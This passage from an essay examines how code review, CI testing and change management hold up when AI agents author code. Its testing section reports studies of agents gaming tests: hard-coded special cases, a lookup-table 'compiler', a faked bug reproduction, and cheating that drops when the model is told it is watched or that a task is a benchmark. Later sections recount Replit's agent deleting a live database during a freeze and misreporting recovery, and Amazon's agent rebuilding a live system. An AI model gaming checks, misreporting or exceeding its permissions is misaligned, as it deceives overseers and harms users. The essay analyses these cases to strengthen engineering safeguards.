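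Agents differ most from people in how they learn from review comments. A junior developer who is told once that the shop keeps all its prices in pence will probably remember it. A comment on a pull request does not change the model behind an agent, and the agent may start its next task with no record of the conversation. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* says that whether guidance persists "depends on how it is retained and reused".

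Teams can retain the lessons from review themselves, for instance in a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of each task. One line in the file can reach every later task at once, which is an advantage over teaching people. But someone has to notice that a comment holds a general lesson, write it down and remove it when it goes out of date. Otherwise reviewers will keep making the same comment. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they took, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. That would make sense if reviewers expect the feedback to improve only the change in front of them.

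### How people review agents' work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers did with 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Only 39% of the pull requests had any recorded review, and in 59% of those the only reviewers were other agents.

The comparison with human authors complicates the impression these figures give that people neglect agents' work. Duma and colleagues also looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The table gives shares of all pull requests in each group.

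| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Two-thirds of the human-written changes had no recorded human review. The low overall figure for agents therefore seems to reflect the habits of particular projects more than reluctance to read agents' code.

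People commented differently on pull requests written by agents than on those written by people. Duma and colleagues classified the human comments using text rules that agreed with manual labels 96.5% of the time. Across all projects, 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests only gave an agent instructions, such as to fix a formatting error or run the tests. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, such instructions made up 26% of people's comments on the agent-written ones and under 2% on the human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and comments addressed to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one.

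Some of the steering may well have been real review, since a person who tells an agent to handle an empty shopping basket has read the code closely enough to see that it doesn't. Many of the comments that did not steer anything were short remarks such as "thanks" rather than careful criticism. Duma and colleagues did not allow for the size or difficulty of the changes, which might also explain some of the difference.

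A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody looked. A maintainer may read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish them from neglect in the record. Most changes at Google also went through with no comment beyond the approval, though every change in the data had at least one approver. Still, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects where changes went through without discussion, so silence is not entirely reassuring. An organization also has little to examine if a change merged without comment later causes an incident.

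Reviewers describe themselves as much stricter than these records suggest. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65% said they began with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human-written one. For human work, the largest group (41%) would approve if tests covered the risky behaviour. For AI work, 24% would accept that, while 55% wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves before approving. Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests on AI-written code, but less willing to rely on them for approval. Several complained that AI-written tests were superficial.

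They also said they tolerated less doubt about AI-written changes. If part of a change was probably right but they had no time to verify it, 44% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the question, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause, twice the share for human-written changes. Technical reasons, such as weak tests or unclear intent, were about equally common for both.

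These are statements about intentions, and some of the questions invited criticism of AI, including one about what made its pull requests harder to approve. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers may believe they are stricter with AI than they are in practice.

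The tone of reviewers' comments is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues ran the review comments on the 3,858 Python pull requests through a program that detects emotions. Comments on agents' work scored higher for neutrality and joy, and lower for anger and disgust, than comments on people's work. The researchers argue that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant, so they miss duplicates.

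That is possible, but the emotion detector was trained on general English and may misread technical talk. It also scored agents' pull requests higher for sadness, which does not fit well with the idea that reviewers were contented. GitHub's guide cites this study as showing that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code. But Huang and colleagues measured the tone of comments, not decisions to approve, and people may see no point in being angry with a machine.

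### If agents are better authors than colleagues

A defender of agents can reply that this holds them to a standard few people meet. Agents now write better code than many colleagues do, so fewer of their changes are defective to begin with and fewer defects escape review. They answer comments at any hour and rewrite a change repeatedly without taking offence or complaining. Over a third of the respondents to Rahman and colleagues already trusted AI-written changes at least as much as human-written ones.

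Agents do not always answer review comments well. GitHub, which sells a coding agent, warns reviewers about "agentic ghosting", in which a pull request gets no response after a careful review, or the agent replies but misses the point and makes no progress. GitHub says this happens more with large pull requests that have no clear plan, and suggests that reviewers ask for them to be split up before reviewing them in detail. Newer agents may well do this less. But an agent also stops answering if the person who started it loses interest and the project has no way to restart it.

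A team that gets sounder code and quicker corrections needs less help from its reviewers in finding defects. It still needs someone to catch the errors that come from missing context, which are the hardest kind for a reviewer who doesn't know the code to spot. Among the respondents who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes were harder to approve, the most common reason (40%) was that AI misses the context of the project or its field.

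Better code does much less to spread knowledge through a team than to reduce defects. When one developer writes a change and another reviews it properly, two people know how it works. If an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who knows, and if an agent also reviews it, there may be nobody. Agents can partly make up for this by explaining the code to anyone who needs to understand it later. Their explanations will probably be adequate on how the code works but less reliable on why the team wanted it that way, unless someone recorded the reason.

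Teaching is harder to replace. If agents take over the small repairs that junior developers used to make, those developers lose the review comments they got on that work. They could learn by reviewing agents' changes instead, as the Microsoft tester learned from reading other people's reviews. But reviewers who don't know the code give shallower feedback, so a team that assigned reviews mainly to train its juniors would be relying on its weakest reviewers to check its agents' work.

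Review can deter sloppy changes by an agent only through the person who assigned the work, because the agent has no reputation among its colleagues and cannot be embarrassed. That person can be embarrassed, provided the change carries their name and colleagues expect them to have read it.

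## Testing gates: what a passing check establishes

An automated test should give the same result for the same code, whoever wrote it. A reviewer may go easier on a senior colleague or believe a fluent explanation, but a test only compares what the code does with what somebody expected it to do. An agent can therefore replace a person more easily under testing than under any other control. This is true only if the author of a change doesn't control the tests, and agents often write tests along with their code.

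### Continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building a program and running its tests every time someone changes it. Miller (2026) recalls in *Pondering Continuous Integration in our new AI World Order* that its original purpose was constant feedback, and links it to Extreme Programming, a way of working that was radical at the time because programmers wrote tests. Many teams now also use the test results as a gate.

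The checks vary in how much of the program they run. A unit test calls one small piece of code with fixed inputs and compares the result with an expected value. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the online shop's checkout and its database. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can spot a function that expects a price but receives a name. Security scans look for leaked passwords, libraries with known vulnerabilities, and code patterns that attackers exploit.

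Passing one kind of check is poor evidence of passing another. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, gave Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Its code passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%, so on at least 40% of them it passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

### What a pass proves

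A pass shows that one revision of the code satisfied one set of tests. Suppose the shop has a function that works out, in pence, what a customer still owes after using a gift card. Two tests follow it:

```python
def amount_due(goods, delivery, gift_card):
    return goods + delivery - gift_card

assert amount_due(2000, 300, 0) == 2300
assert amount_due(2000, 300, 500) == 1800
```

Both tests pass, and they run every line of the function, but neither covers a gift card worth more than the order. A customer who spends a £50 card on a £23 order owes minus £27, and the shop might pay out the difference. A function that returned 2300 without a card and 1800 with any card would also pass.

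A pass can also go out of date. If a colleague's change merges first, the two changes may fail together even if each works alone, so some teams retest each change on top of whatever merged just before it. A pass is also only as reliable as the system that records it. At Bashi AI, a script recorded failed checks as passing.

A failed check is not conclusive either. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because their author wrote them to validate one specific change. Such tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

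### When the author can satisfy the test without doing the work

An author whose change fails a test can correct the code or change the test. Changing the test is sometimes right, as when the shop raises its delivery charge and the old expected totals become wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists abuses observed among coding agents, including altering tests or expected outputs, marking tests to be skipped, and writing code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests.

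Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured how often three of Anthropic's models did this. The tasks were short programming problems whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every cheat was on a problem where one test had a wrong expected value, and the agent wrote a special case to match it. If the shop's second test wrongly expected 1700, the equivalent would be a line that returned 1700 whenever the gift card was worth exactly 500. The agents could edit the tests, but none of the cheats left an edited test behind.

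Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and ran the same 60 problems again.

| Gist of the added sentence | Problems on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| This session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved the ordinary versions of the problems as often as before. The result suggests that the prospect of review can influence an agent directly, as well as through the person who assigned the work. But the plain instruction worked best, so the other sentences may have mainly reminded Sonnet that special cases were unwelcome.

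Agents also disclosed more when Ghosh asked for a final report. They reported the special case in all 55 cheats in this part of the study, while Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheats without that request.

Agents can fail in the same way without cheating. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while the researchers held back tests that combined those features. The measure was a simple difference:

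gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a sound program should have had a gap near zero. The study covered gpt-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely.

The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent, Codex, ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up the answers, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between attempts kept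 the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often an agent built features that worked alone but not together. One database handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups as separate jobs. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it could not carry information from one step to the next when a query needed all three. A hurried human programmer could make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues count the result as "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without meeting its purpose, but they accept that the agent did not game the tests deliberately.

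The gap shrank with stronger models and grew with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents wrote whole programs from scratch, so the typical gap is probably smaller for a pull request that changes a few dozen lines.

An agent may fabricate the evidence for a repair. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a test that fails on the old code, and Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes trying something similar with Codex, running what may have been GPT-5.0 or 5.1. Asked which commit had introduced a bug, Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before it and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still found that the agent saved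 a lot of time. A test that fails before a repair and passes after it is good evidence only if it runs the real code in an environment the team controls.

Newer models seem to cheat less, but the evidence is mixed. On a different set of impossible problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time and the later Mythos Preview 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, unofficial notes on an Anthropic model card. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on tasks with a tempting planted shortcut, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The same Opus model cheated on under 3% of Ghosh's problems, so these rates depend heavily on the task.

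Fable 5.2's low rate may also understate how often it cheats. On one of the planted tasks, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). When it cheated, Fable 5.2 sometimes also misreported the numbers its code used, so asking for a final report may not work as well with this model as it did in Ghosh's study. The post describes all this as very tentative, after a couple of days' work.

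### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

A change can solve the problem without gaming the tests, pass all of them and still be one that the project's maintainers wouldn't want. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark grades each solution by checking that tests that failed before the original fix now pass and that tests that passed before it still do.

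METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 agent-written pull requests as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgments vary. After METR adjusted for that, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes.

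Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which a team could put in an agent's instructions. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem at all. People commonly expect tests to catch those faults.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting might resolve many of the problems. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

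Later models have kept improving. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes Anthropic's results on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades changes with hidden tests and a list of quality criteria. On its main set, Fable 5 scored 46.3% in June 2026, compared with 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 25.5% for GPT-5.5. Grading against a list of criteria differs from a maintainer's review, so these scores cannot show how much METR's figure has changed. They suggest that good code was still harder to produce than code that passes visible tests.

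### When changes outnumber the machines

Running tests takes computers and time. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September (Anthropic, 2026). It now describes its bottleneck as source control, builds and CI rather than coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI jobs multiplied 25-fold in six months, and that it patched its test-selection system three times before finding a lasting solution. Galbraith (2026), in *CI is changing*, explains that the selection system could not keep up, so Anthropic often reran tests it did not need. Galbraith's company sells faster CI, but the account is consistent with Anthropic's own.

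Test selection means running only the tests that a change could affect. The payments company Stripe has about 100,000 test files for its main Ruby codebase, and running them all one after another would take four months. While each test runs, Stripe's system records every file the test opens. For a new change, it finds the files that differ from an earlier build and runs the tests that opened them. An average build runs about 5% of the tests, and half of all builds run less than 0.5%.

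Test selection can miss a test that matters. At Stripe, some tests list the contents of a folder without opening the files, so a new file could change the result even though no record connects that file to the test. Stripe always runs those tests, and it reruns tests that failed earlier so that a failure isn't missed when the next change touches something else. File records also wouldn't show that a test depends on an outside service, such as the company that processes the shop's card payments.

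A system that selects tests by tracing which code files use which others has a different weakness, because it can miss tests that a change affects. According to OpenClaw's *Testing and CI*, some of the project's tests start the whole program through a shared helper, and the trace stops at the helper. The developers therefore list by hand which extra tests to run when particular parts of the code change, and run the complete set daily.

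Some organizations also postpone tests. Google runs fast tests before a merge and more comprehensive ones afterwards, according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (2025). As demand grows, the second round takes longer and developers learn about breakages later. A faulty change can therefore pass its gate and enter the shared codebase before the test that would have caught the fault has run.

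A team can handle more code changes without running fewer tests. Galbraith describes how Linear, which makes project-management software, cut the wait on each pull request to about five minutes while running four times as many tests. It did this with about a dozen small improvements, such as dividing the tests more evenly among machines.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, cause more harm the more often tests are run. If a change has to pass 500 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Developers get used to false alarms and rerun the tests. But if a real fault makes a test fail half the time, the test has a seven-in-eight chance of passing at least once in three tries. An unattended agent may rerun a check many times, so a team would do well to limit reruns and record every failure.

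A single fault can also cause several false alarms at once. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a music app whose shared test data stopped loading properly, which made several open pull requests fail. An agent that attributes such a failure to its own change may rewrite correct code.

### Tests that are harder to satisfy dishonestly

A team can protect its tests from the code's author by requiring a code owner's approval for any edit to them and running them on a machine that the agent cannot touch. Ghosh copied each agent's finished work out of its sandbox after the sandbox had stopped, then ran the checks on the copy. These measures prevent tampering with the tests, but they wouldn't have prevented any of the cheats Ghosh observed, which were all in the code itself. Ghosh's fixed rules for spotting cheats caught only 27 of the 55, while an AI judge caught them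 all.

Hidden tests expose special cases, but someone other than the code's author has to write them, and they become less hidden each time an agent learns that it failed one. Showing the agent more tests is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points.

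Property-based tests replace fixed examples with a rule, and a program generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule might be that the amount due is never below zero or above the price of goods and delivery. A randomly generated large gift card would soon expose the faulty function. But a function that always returned zero would also satisfy the rule, so the team still needs tests with fixed examples. Random inputs may also miss a fault that appears only for one value in a million.

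Bernstein's *Testing & CI Hardening Reference* shows how one software project combines such methods. The project runs a short round of property-based tests on every pull request and a deeper one overnight. It also uses mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small errors into the changed code to see whether the tests fail. This can reveal tests that check almost nothing, but it is less effective at finding missing cases. If the tool swapped the plus and minus signs in the shop's function, the two original tests would catch every swap, but the function would still leave the shop owing money to anyone with a large gift card.

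Formal proof establishes the most, because a machine-checked proof covers every possible input. It used to be too expensive for most software, but the cost is falling fast. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An agent could now plausibly prove that the shop's corrected function always returns the price of the goods plus delivery, minus the gift card, or zero if that total is negative.

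The proof would not show that this is the right rule. If the shop doesn't let gift cards pay for delivery, a customer with a £50 card and £20 of goods owes £3 for delivery, but the proven function charges nothing. An author who writes the specification has the same power as one who edits the tests, so someone else needs to approve the specification. The proof also assumes that the rest of the system, including the database and the payment company, behaves as expected. Live use can reveal that such an assumption is wrong, which is one reason to release new code to a few customers first.

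## Change management: authorizing, staging and reversing releases

Change management is the set of rules for releasing code to customers once it has passed review and tests. It draws on two traditions. One is prior authorization, in which somebody has to permit a release before it happens. The other is damage limitation, in which the organization accepts that some bad releases will get through and tries to keep each one small, brief and easy to withdraw. Most organizations use both, but an author working at an agent's speed affects the two very differently.

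### Permission before release

The most formal kind of prior authorization is approval by a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who meet, often weekly, to decide which changes may go ahead. Whoever wants to release a change files a request that gives the reason, the systems affected, the test results, the risks and a plan for reversing it. Routine changes usually have standing approval. In an emergency, one or two senior people can approve a repair at once, and the team completes the paperwork afterwards. An organization may also declare a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. An online shop might do this in the weeks before Christmas.

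Survey research has linked these boards to slower releases but not to fewer failures. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now part of Google, surveys software teams about how they work and how well their releases go. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures, while their releases failed about as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that formal outside approval made failures less frequent.

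These are correlations from surveys, and an organization with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. But there are plausible reasons for a board to do little good. Its members have rarely read the code, so they mostly judge the submitted form. Waiting for the next meeting also encourages teams to bundle many changes into one release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

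Agents make both problems worse. Filling in a request used to take someone time, which discouraged careless requests, but an agent can write a persuasive risk assessment in seconds. Agents also increase the number of changes to review. A board that spent one minute on each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 daily changes would need 500 hours a day.

### What auditors ask for

The two most common American audit requirements don't specifically call for a board, though some teams keep one because they believe their auditors insist on it.

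SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. Business customers often ask for one before they buy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Under criterion CC8.1, the company should authorize, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures before implementing them. According to the guidance, it should also have a process for emergency changes. An auditor typically samples the year's changes and asks for evidence that each went through the company's own process. A pull request with a passing required check and a recorded approval provides much of that evidence.

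The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies to companies listed on American stock exchanges. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Because software produces the financial figures, auditors check who can change the relevant programs and how the company tests and approves changes. If the online shop were a listed company, the audit would probably cover the repair to its gift-card calculation, because an unspent gift card is a debt the shop has to report, but it would not cover a change to the colour of a button.

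Neither SOC 2 nor Sarbanes-Oxley requires a licensed engineer to write or approve anything. Only the accountant needs a licence. So an agent can write an audited change, but it is harder for an auditor to decide who may approve it.

### Limiting the damage

In a staged release, a team first gives the new version to a small group, often called a canary, and watches error rates, complaints and sales. If nothing looks wrong, the team extends the release to more users in steps. Otherwise it rolls back, returning everyone to the previous version. A team can also put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the code on or off without another release.

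Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and a faulty version overcharges on every one. If the team needs three hours to notice the fault and withdraw the version, a full release produces 3,000 wrong orders, while a release to 1% of customers produces 30.

Staging works less well for rare faults. If only one order in 200 uses a gift card, the 1% group will place about 30 orders in those three hours, and there is an 86% chance that none will use one. The team would then probably widen a release that still had the fault. It could wait longer, but a team that releases several times a day would soon have overlapping canaries and trouble telling them apart. Separate feature flags help because the team can turn off one change and leave the rest running.

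The procedure is the same whoever wrote the code. It works only if the release goes through the stages, and organizations run entirely by people have failed to ensure that.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of one bad release. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened.

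Knight's order router, which sent customers' orders to exchanges, still contained a function that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace the old function and reused the flag that had activated it. From July 27 Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight.

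When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident. An automatic stop on the router would have contained this mistake and many others, but Knight had none. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the program sending the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff watching it had to know them. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and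 staff generally did not read them.

Knight had installed the new code in stages, but this revealed no problem, presumably because the orders that used the code did not begin until August 1. The rollback then made matters worse because the previous version was itself unsafe. When staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, the old function ran on those servers as well.

Securities rules required Knight's chief executive to certify the firm's risk controls every year, but this personal accountability did not help much either. In 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and had not noticed the error.

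### CrowdStrike's single stage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On July 19, 2024, it released an update that crashed about 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's count and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for one type of update listed 21, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Tests and earlier updates had accepted any value for the last input, so the program never needed to read it. The July update required a specific value there, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validator had passed the update because it was also written for 21 inputs.

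Gaps in tests are common, and a staged release would have limited the harm from this one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already staged new versions of the program itself, releasing them first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update counted as configuration data rather than code, and it did not go through those stages. CrowdStrike has since added stages for such updates, with a waiting period at each one, and lets customers decide when and where to install the updates.

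The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those already crashing and restarting. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations to be online again.

An organization could easily repeat this mistake with agents by putting their pull requests through every gate while letting them edit live settings directly. The slips at Knight and CrowdStrike were a missed server and a miscounted list, and a licensing exam seems unlikely to screen out people who might make them.

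### The database Replit's agent deleted

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into building an app there when the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

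In its own account, SaaStr mostly blames the setup. The app used one database for both development and live customers, which Lemkin's team had not realized. The freeze was a set of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and the platform could not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, although it can usually read a copy. If a new version of an app changes the structure of the live database, Replit flags anything that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

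A human developer with the same access could have wiped the data by typing a command into the wrong window. Separating development from live data is a standard precaution against such mistakes, and it would have prevented this deletion. But few employees would keep making changes after eleven written warnings, or assure the owner that the data was gone without checking for a backup. The deletion was possible because the live data was not kept separate, and the agent's conduct made it much more likely.

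The agent said it had panicked, but an agent's account of its own motives is no better evidence than its account of its code. Its false statement about recovery may have come from ignorance, since SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Newer agents may well follow instructions more reliably, but a freeze that exists only as an instruction would still depend on agents obeying it.

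### Amazon's outages

In one of two disputed episodes at Amazon, its coding agent, Kiro, tore down and replaced part of a live system in December 2025, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. This took down a cost-tracking tool for Amazon's cloud customers in mainland China. After the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon called it user error. It said an engineer's role had misconfigured permissions, and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon also said the effect was extremely limited, but it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

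A senior Amazon employee gave the Financial Times a less flattering account, quoted by The Stack, saying that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Both accounts can be true. Excess permissions let the agent destroy a live service, and nobody was in a position to stop it. An experienced engineer might have hesitated before rebuilding a running system to fix a fault, but Amazon's remedy would restrain rash engineers and agents alike.

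In the second episode, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

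Internal documents complicate the denial. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for the meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but the reference was removed before the meeting. In a note to staff, the executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for releases to the most critical parts of the store. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes this as a temporary set of controls on about 335 systems, with extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one of the outages.

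As reported, the extra approvals in the 90-day regime depend on how critical the system is, so they would apply to human and AI-assisted changes alike. This is consistent with Amazon's statement that it made no special rule for AI users. It remains unclear whether managers ever intended to require senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, which would give that work a lower status than an ordinary contributor's.

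The engineer could have made the same mistake without an agent by reading the old wiki page directly. But the page might have shown how old it was, which an agent's confident summary can hide. Amazon itself concluded that its systems let one user error spread further than it should have, which suggests that a limit on damage was missing.

### Faster authors and more failures

DORA's surveys suggest that AI has made releases less stable, meaning that more of them fail or need urgent repair. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with higher output but still with lower stability.

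More detailed figures come from Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software. On its busiest weekdays, it merged about 30 changes a day in early 2025 and 74 in April 2026. In June 2026, AI contributed to at least 82.6% of its new lines of code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents rose from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 (1.7 times as many) and 53 in the second (2.9 times), while merged changes rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level.

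Incidents rose roughly in line with changes, so there is little sign that each change became riskier. But the number of incidents still nearly tripled, and Honeycomb says the teams that handled them felt the strain. It reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits this to barriers between components, feature flags, grouped releases and access restricted to what each job needs. Honeycomb sells to teams with this problem and is describing its own success, but it also published the unflattering results from the second quarter.

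Multiplying escaped defects by the average harm brings in severity, which the escaped-defects formula leaves out:

total harm = escaped defects × average harm per defect

If an organization makes 2.5 times as many changes of the same quality, it has to cut the average harm per faulty change by 60% to keep total harm the same. It could instead catch more defects before release, but the extra changes already put pressure on review and testing. Detecting and rolling back faulty changes faster may take less effort.

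Rollback also gets harder if the team waits. A fault that Honeycomb finds a day late may have 74 newer changes on top of it instead of 30, and some of them may rely on the faulty code. An agent acting on a live system can also do a lot before anyone reads its first command. The SEC said that speed in automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight's router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. People monitoring an agent would be just as slow, so the stop has to be automatic.

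### Actions with no way back

What an organization can do about effects that outlast a rollback depends on the action.

| Action | What the organization can do afterwards | Control needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data | Restore a backup, without whatever customers entered since | No permission to delete, and backups that someone has tested |
| Sending money or trading shares | Ask for it back, or sell at a loss | Automatic limits on amount and rate |
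| Emailing customers | Send a correction | A small first batch |
| Exposing private data | Close the leak and tell the people affected | Restricted access to the data |
| Crashing customers' machines | Repair each machine | Staged release |

Delaying some of these actions can make them reversible. If a user removes a live database, Replit keeps it for seven days before deleting it permanently, and support staff can recover it in the meantime. The shop could likewise hold large refunds for an hour before paying them.

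Prior authorization still makes sense where a delay is impossible. A person can't usefully approve thousands of routine changes a day, but can carefully check the few that would erase customer records or send out a large sum. This requirement has to be built into the system's permissions. Lemkin's agent was instructed not to proceed without human approval, but it still had a working connection to the live database.

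## Separation of duties when agents use people's accounts

A platform can reserve a decision for people only if it can distinguish people from agents, and usually it can only identify the account being used. This matters most for separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make a change and authorize it. If an agent approves changes through a colleague's account, the records can show that two people took part when at most one did.

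### Preventing fraud and catching errors

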